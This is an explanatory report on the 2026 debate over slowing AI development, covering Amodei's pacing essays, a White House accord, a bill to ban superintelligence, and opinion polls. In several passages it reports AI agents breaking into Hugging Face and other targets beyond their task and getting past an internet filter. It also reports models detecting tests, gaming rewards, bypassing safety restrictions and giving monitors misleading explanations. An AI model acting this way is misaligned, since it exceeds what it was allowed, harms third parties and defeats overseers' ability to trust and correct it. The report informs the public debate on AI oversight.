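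In another interview, for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was objecting to the race itself, not to a particular breach of the rules. His first-hand evidence is mostly about attitudes. He described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them.

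Coxon was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face break-in had made more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race. He wrote that this might take costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it was all going to happen anyway.

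### How colleagues and critics answered

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two senior colleagues still at Anthropic supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

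Their support was more limited than it looked. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period. If the risk built up at a steady rate, 10 per cent over ten years would come to a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. And because Coxon wrote "could", someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can agree with the sentence, as can someone who puts it at 50.

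Even so, it is unusual for the head of a company's alignment research to admit that the company has no plan for the problem it was founded to solve. Such an admission seems unlikely to attract investors, although critics had long suspected companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Fortune (2026) noted that resigning researchers had until then mostly criticised OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely escaped criticism.

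Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from inflating the company's value, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. His sacrifice was smaller than that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who believed in 2024 that he was giving up shares that were already his.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That forecast failed, which is a good reason to be wary of Coxon's dates but a weaker reason to dismiss his concern about self-improvement, because AI now does far more of the companies' research than it did in 2023.

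Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* objected to Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous, citing greenhouse gas emissions and a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. Axios' journalists said that nobody outside the companies could check warnings this vague, but they still thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

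### Amodei's first essay

Amodei had long argued that Anthropic could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety. By the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, he no longer thought this was enough. He now wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up.

He had changed his mind for two reasons. One was that he had seen AI development speed up since about the summer, as AI took on more of the work of building the next generation. He wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

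The other was the Hugging Face break-in, where agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei argued that the damage was small because the agents' abilities were limited. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

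The investigation of the break-in supports what he says about the agents' behaviour. His forecast also assumes that misbehaviour will not decline as models improve and that defenders will not keep pace with attackers. Neither assumption is certain, but Anthropic had just reported that its own incidents were worse than it had first said, so better behaviour can't be counted on. Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

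He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company takes in a permanent team of embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
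3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require them to take it too. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would let outsiders confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace, but in September there was no agreed pace, and their presence alone would not slow training. The second step contains the limits on speed, and Anthropic can't take it alone.

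He wrote that some forms of that coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. But because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he proposed legislation.

### Why pacing is not a halt

Pacing, as Amodei described it, would let training and technical progress continue. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Progress would "still seem fast". He objected to a halt partly because of what AI might do for medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He also feared that a halt would leave the technology to authoritarian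 states.

He wanted companies to use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, test models for longer, and work on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He argued that current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, whereas working on the alignment of the 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

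How much extra time pacing provides depends on how the companies measure it. Suppose a company takes two months to develop each new model, then adds one month of safety work. It now produces a model every three months, two-thirds of its old speed. If better AI tools then halve the development time, the company returns to its old speed of one model every two months, though researchers still get their month with each model. A limit on the growth of capability would therefore do more to slow progress than a fixed delay, but that growth is much harder to measure.

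Amodei also wanted to prevent China from overtaking the United States during an American slowdown. He supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. These measures would protect the American lead that gives companies room to slow down. They would also make the third step harder, since Chinese leaders are unlikely to welcome a safety agreement with a country that is trying to hold them back.

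### What the other company heads promised

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company had discussed few other topics as much in recent weeks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. This was the most concrete response Amodei received, but it covered only the step of his plan that would not by itself slow AI development.

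Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" and made no commitments. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei had asked for something different, and withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he said Meta had held back its Muse model for safety and security reasons. A company can delay a product on its own, but Amodei's case for coordination was about longer delays, which a company facing competitors would find harder to sustain.

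All of these men had money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build infrastructure and develop AI faster. Investors could see a call for a slower pace as a sign of responsibility or a threat to growth, so it is hard to tell whether these interests made the men more or less likely to call for one.

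### What the companies did

The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began giving selected customers GPT-6 Astra two days later. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. The releases are consistent with the essay, which said that progress would continue, but they show that pacing of this kind might change little of what customers see.

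According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI ended that run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

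OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about how much stopped. News reports generally described a pause in training its latest models, but if "with tool-use" applies to training as well as to inference, pretraining may have continued, because a model learning to predict text does not use tools. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which it would judge for itself, as it had in August.

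On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Giving up a planned release loses a company sales, so this is better evidence of caution than a post on X. But OpenAI was reacting to faults it had found in one model, and neither of its decisions in September committed it to slowing down before it found the next fault, as Amodei was asking companies to do.

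### Trump's answer

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he was "not going to stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as Common Dreams reported. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. The next day Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council of the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press.

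Trump had also decided that the government should call AI "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". On 29 September he ordered agencies to use the term where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This may cause confusion when lawmakers try to restrict superintelligence in the usual sense, because government documents would also call ordinary chatbots "super intelligence", though nobody was proposing to ban them.

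### The White House accord

On the day of that order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company agreed to:

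- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts on them.

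The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Some of this addresses real failures. OpenAI's monitoring was slow to detect the Hugging Face break-in, and someone assigned to check the monitoring might have found the weakness earlier. Meta had also admitted that one of its models reached the internet through a testing error and hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

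But the signatories did not name an auditor or choose a method of testing. An embedded evaluator would satisfy the third commitment, and so might an auditor who visits once a year and reads whatever the company provides. The auditors would report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas Amodei had wanted evaluators who could tell the outside world whether a company was keeping its promises. None of the four commitments concerns speed, so Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a joint slowdown, could welcome the accord as "a significant positive step" without changing his position.

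### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump had hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the week before the accord. On 25 September the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. American officials called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

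A channel of this kind could be useful if, for example, a swarm of American test agents broke into Chinese computers, because the American government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel would not slow the work that produced the agents. In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had also asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspections are closer than a channel to what a joint slowdown would need.

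### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, and unveiled the bill on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

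The sponsors described what they would ban in three different ways. The first two descriptions below come from Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they published with their announcement, and from a 3 September press release by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The third comes from their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

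| Description | Ability compared with people | Other grounds for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Early summary | Matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily do so after modification | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Release of 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Able to overthrow governments, or has abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
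| Release of 23 September | Exceeds people "across most domains" | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The differences would matter in court. A model that was as good as a competent professional at law, medicine and programming, but no better, could be illegal forever under the early summary but would be legal after the pause under the later wording, as long as it was not dangerous in the other ways. OpenAI had told reporters in early September that its latest model amounted to AGI, so the early wording might have covered a product already on sale. It is unclear from all three descriptions whether a model would be compared with an average person or with the best expert.

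The bill would also ban what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar's examples were an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. This ban could apply to AI models much sooner than the ban on superintelligence, since existing models sometimes deceive people in tests. He also said the bill targets recursive self-improvement and would immediately stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how much human involvement it required.

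Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced models and get its approval before releasing them to the public. A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could be dissolved and have its charter cancelled, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

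The pause would last until the new cabinet department was ready, which would take time. A government that disliked AI could prolong the pause by writing the rules slowly, while one that wanted to speed AI up could appoint a friendly secretary and quickly write weak rules. The second seems more likely under Trump, so the permanent ban would give stronger protection than the pause, if someone enforced it.

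### Employees who supported the ban

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Associated Press reported their statements in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which the Los Angeles Times carried.

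They were asking for much more than their employers had. Amodei and Altman wanted to keep building stronger models, but more slowly, and the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* had asked only for the means to slow down later. The bill would immediately stop the most advanced work and outlaw its final goal. Scholz called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", while the bill would make it permanent. These few endorsements don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

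Sanders's office argued that the bill would only hold companies to their own promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could not make a dangerous model safe. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. According to Sanders's office, none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. This claim overlooks the training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in August, but those pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise in February.

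### The bill's prospects

The bill had little chance of passing in a Congress controlled by Republicans, who had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won both houses in the November elections, though Trump could still veto it. Sanders said AI companies were spending tens of millions of dollars on those elections.

Some people who shared the sponsors' worry did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar said others, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, and Sanders pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail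 Gorbachev. But the American pause would start without waiting for China. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the pause than to the ban, which concerns systems that nobody has yet claimed to have built.

Other politicians were trying smaller measures. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to speed up the introduction of a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan.

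On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI, where people who worked at the companies or had recently left them expressed alarm, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). A city can decide which AI systems its own agencies buy and use, but it has far less influence over how fast companies in California train new ones.

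## What the public and AI researchers say in surveys

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they worry more about hacking and jobs than about extinction. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Another 27 per cent thought the speed was about right, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026). "Too quickly" was the answer of 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

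About eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, roughly half about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important without having to choose between them.

They may also have understood "human control" differently. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision alone on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Someone thinking of parole could want human control without considering a system that resists being switched off.

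ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about particular dangers of AI from 9 to 13 October. The margin of error was 2 points, or 2.8 for questions that only half the sample answered. Fifty-seven per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, though half thought it was good for them personally, according to ABC's report, which The Pulse of NH carried as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

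| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who saw a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The third danger resembles a gradual loss of control, and almost twice as many people saw a high risk of it as of extinction. Hacking ranked first. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, but the survey question did not distinguish between an AI system acting on its own and one directed by a criminal.

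### How many people fear extinction

Poll results depend heavily on the question asked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a "moderate risk". Without the people who chose "moderate", the figure drops to 37 per cent, close to ABC's 33 per cent.

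The polling firm YouGov asks how concerned people are, which differs from asking how likely they think extinction is, because a person can be very concerned about a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying. In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In the same poll, 43 per cent were that concerned about humanity ending from any cause. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since AI is one of the possible causes, so naming a cause evidently makes people more worried. AI ranked fifth of nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

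People's answers about AI sometimes seem inconsistent. Android Central (2025) reported on a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in which most thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day. Yet 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so some people must have given both answers. The two beliefs are compatible, since AI could kill people without being cleverer than them, but most of the practitioners describe a different danger.

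### Too fast, slow down, pause or ban

Polls on the speed of AI development have produced fairly similar results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 63 per cent of the 5,119 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in February 2026, before the summer's break-ins, thought AI was advancing too quickly. Another 19 per cent chose "about the right pace", and 16 per cent chose "not sure", which Pew offered as an answer. In the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone chose a view on speed, 27 per cent thought it about right. Unsure people may choose the middle answer when they have to pick one. Other results in 2026 ranged from 57 per cent "too fast" for Blue Rose Research (2026), which works for Democratic campaigns, to 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

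Fewer people support a slowdown than say AI is developing too fast. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Almost a third were unsure or did not answer.

For a pause, YouGov ran an experiment shortly after the 2023 letter. It randomly gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development:

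- With no arguments, 57 per cent supported the pause and 22 per cent opposed it.
- With a mention of the technology leaders' letter and its fears, 61 per cent supported it and 19 per cent opposed it.
- With the letter and its critics' reply, 60 per cent supported it and 20 per cent opposed it.

Only about 330 people answered each version, so the margin on each figure is roughly 5 points and the differences could easily be due to chance. Two polls with the same wording differed by more. Earlier that month, YouGov had put the second version to more than 20,000 adults, and 69 per cent supported the pause. YouGov ran that poll sooner after the letter and first asked people whether AI might overtake human intelligence, so the news or the question order may have mattered more than the wording.

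Campaign groups paid for several of the polls on stronger measures. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The interviews took place between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition.

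The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* shows that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the institute, which campaigns for safety rules, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Given a choice between required safety standards and an outright ban on more powerful systems, 66 per cent chose the standards and 21 per cent the ban. Given a choice between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent no regulation. A campaigner could truthfully report that either 21 or 63 per cent of voters prefer a ban, although part of the gap may be because a temporary ban is milder than an outright one.

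Pollsters can also decide which fears people choose between. The Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI, and the top-rated reasons were extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

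Hardly any of this evidence shows whether Americans would support slowing AI development even if China did not slow down. The Reuters/Ipsos poll came closest, with 73 per cent saying safe and responsible development was more important for the United States and 23 per cent choosing staying ahead of other countries. But respondents could choose safety without accepting that the United States would fall behind, so those who expected it to manage both would probably choose safety too. A better question would state how many months of its lead the country might lose by slowing down.

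The public wants AI regulated but doubts that anyone will do it well. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026 and found that 75 per cent wanted more regulation of AI. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Many people also distrust AI companies. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May, 78 per cent said these companies try to give themselves more power. People can therefore agree with Amodei about the speed of AI without trusting his company.

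### What has changed since 2023

Repeating a question in the same words measures change in opinion more reliably than comparing different polls. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, and YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about extinction.

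| Answer | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April | 37% in March, 43% in June | no figure |

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the big rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, when the "more concerned" share went from 38 to 52 per cent. It has barely moved since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes attitudes that improved until 2025 and then soured again, most of all among adults under 30. In that group, the share who think AI does more harm than good was 30 per cent in 2023 and 47 per cent in 2026. YouGov (2025) and Napolitan News Service (2025) also found that negative views rose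 during 2025. In Napolitan's polls of registered voters, 34 per cent called AI bad for America in June 2023, 28 per cent in July 2025 and 40 per cent that December.

Most of this polling took place before the events of summer 2026. The latest Pew Research Center (2026) survey, of 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points, ended on 28 June. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question before and after the September warnings. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, but with about 1,300 people in each poll, a 3-point change may be chance. If the practitioners' warnings have changed public opinion, the effect is too small or too recent to see clearly.

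### Britain and China

In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a 10-point jump in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. The jump came in the year of the one-sentence extinction statement, but also the year ChatGPT became popular. More recent British research has focused on work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported in May that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five thought AI would cause civil unrest.

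Good evidence from China is scarce. In an international Ipsos survey in 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The question was also about products on sale, and people who like those may still want the government to restrict more powerful systems.

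### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, the organisation where Katja Grace works, surveys researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asks them, among other things, how likely the long-run effects of advanced AI are to be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

| Edition | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
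| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

In the 2023 edition, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Researchers' answers, like other people's, vary with the wording. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance of this happening because people could not control AI systems, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely. It is safer to conclude that many researchers take the danger seriously than to rely on any particular number.

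AI Impacts also asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, including 5 per cent who chose much slower, while 27 per cent chose the current speed and 38 per cent chose faster progress.

The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were therefore not unusual in their field. Those who wanted the six-month pause were in a minority, because most of the field did not want even a modest slowdown. The practitioners who now ask for a slower pace are closer to the American public on this question than to AI researchers in 2023.

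These results come only from the 15 per cent of researchers who replied. The survey overstates researchers' worry if the worried were more likely to reply, and understates it if they were tired of the subject and less likely to. Grace had also argued publicly for slowing AI down, but that is not evidence of which way the replies were skewed. More important, the researchers answered almost three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Many of them also work at universities, and no comparable survey covers the staff of frontier companies. The nearest substitute is the list of signatures on the July 2026 statement, which is little evidence of what staff who did not sign think.

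In 2024, Pew compared the views of the US public with those of about 1,000 experts in the United States who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. The Next Web (2026) reported that 73 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, against 23 per cent of the public. But more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Someone can expect great benefits from AI and still want limits on it, as Amodei does.

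Working in technology more generally seems to make little difference to how concerned people are. In a YouGov survey, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the industry were concerned about technology ending humanity, against 41 per cent of the public. Most technology workers have never trained an AI model, so the survey is weak evidence about those who have.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

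Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections on 3 November, and several had campaigned against data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most voters also thought AI did more harm than good. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had both made data centres central to their campaigns.

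But voters readily call things a major factor. In the same exit polls, roughly nine in ten said government corruption was one, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Brown and Hinojosa won in a year when Democrats did well in many places, so finding out whether the data centre issue helped them would require comparing them with similar Democrats who campaigned on other issues.

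WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) draws on an Associated Press survey of more than 100,000 voters. It mentions inflation, opposition to Trump and the wish for Congress to restrain him, but not AI.

The clearest votes were on local measures to restrict data centres, most of which passed. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that 21 of them were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres, but both points are fair. People also oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that opponents in Quinnipiac's phone poll of 1,397 adults mainly mentioned electricity costs, water use and noise.

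Fear of extinction seems to have had even less influence on votes. In Jain's poll before the election, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not name it. They may not have meant the answer very seriously, or may have seen no way to vote on it. In the ABC poll in October, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI.

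## November 2026: proposals to put limits into law

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to stop training new models. Six days later, the heads of both companies published proposals to limit the whole industry.

Daily Sabah describes the technical problems that worried Mills's sources. Reinforcement learning can teach a strong model to game its rewards and bypass its safety restrictions. The most advanced internal models also write misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them, which makes the cheating harder to notice.

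Some sources thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the companies could keep future models for internal use and offer limited access through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. Limiting access would make misuse harder, but the companies' own staff and agents would still work with the full model.

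An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, but this did not address the concerns of the staff who were worried about training. Anthropic's spokesperson came closer to addressing them, saying that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

More than two dozen sources are good evidence that the debate was real and that some staff wanted to halt training. But the two companies together employ roughly 16,000 people, so it is hard to infer how many colleagues agreed. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources ran the tests themselves rather than only hearing about them.

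Public testimony could settle some of this. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act.

### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that the danger of AI is not fixed but depends on how people build and govern it. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

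1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to take them in, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
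4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** Companies may not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The assessments, tests and evaluators would mainly help the government learn what the companies are building, while the waiting period and the thresholds would slow the companies down. Amodei also wanted the law to cover training and internal use, where the summer's break-ins happened. Anthropic's earlier proposals for risk assessments had applied to models on sale.

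Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Companies would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the new law.

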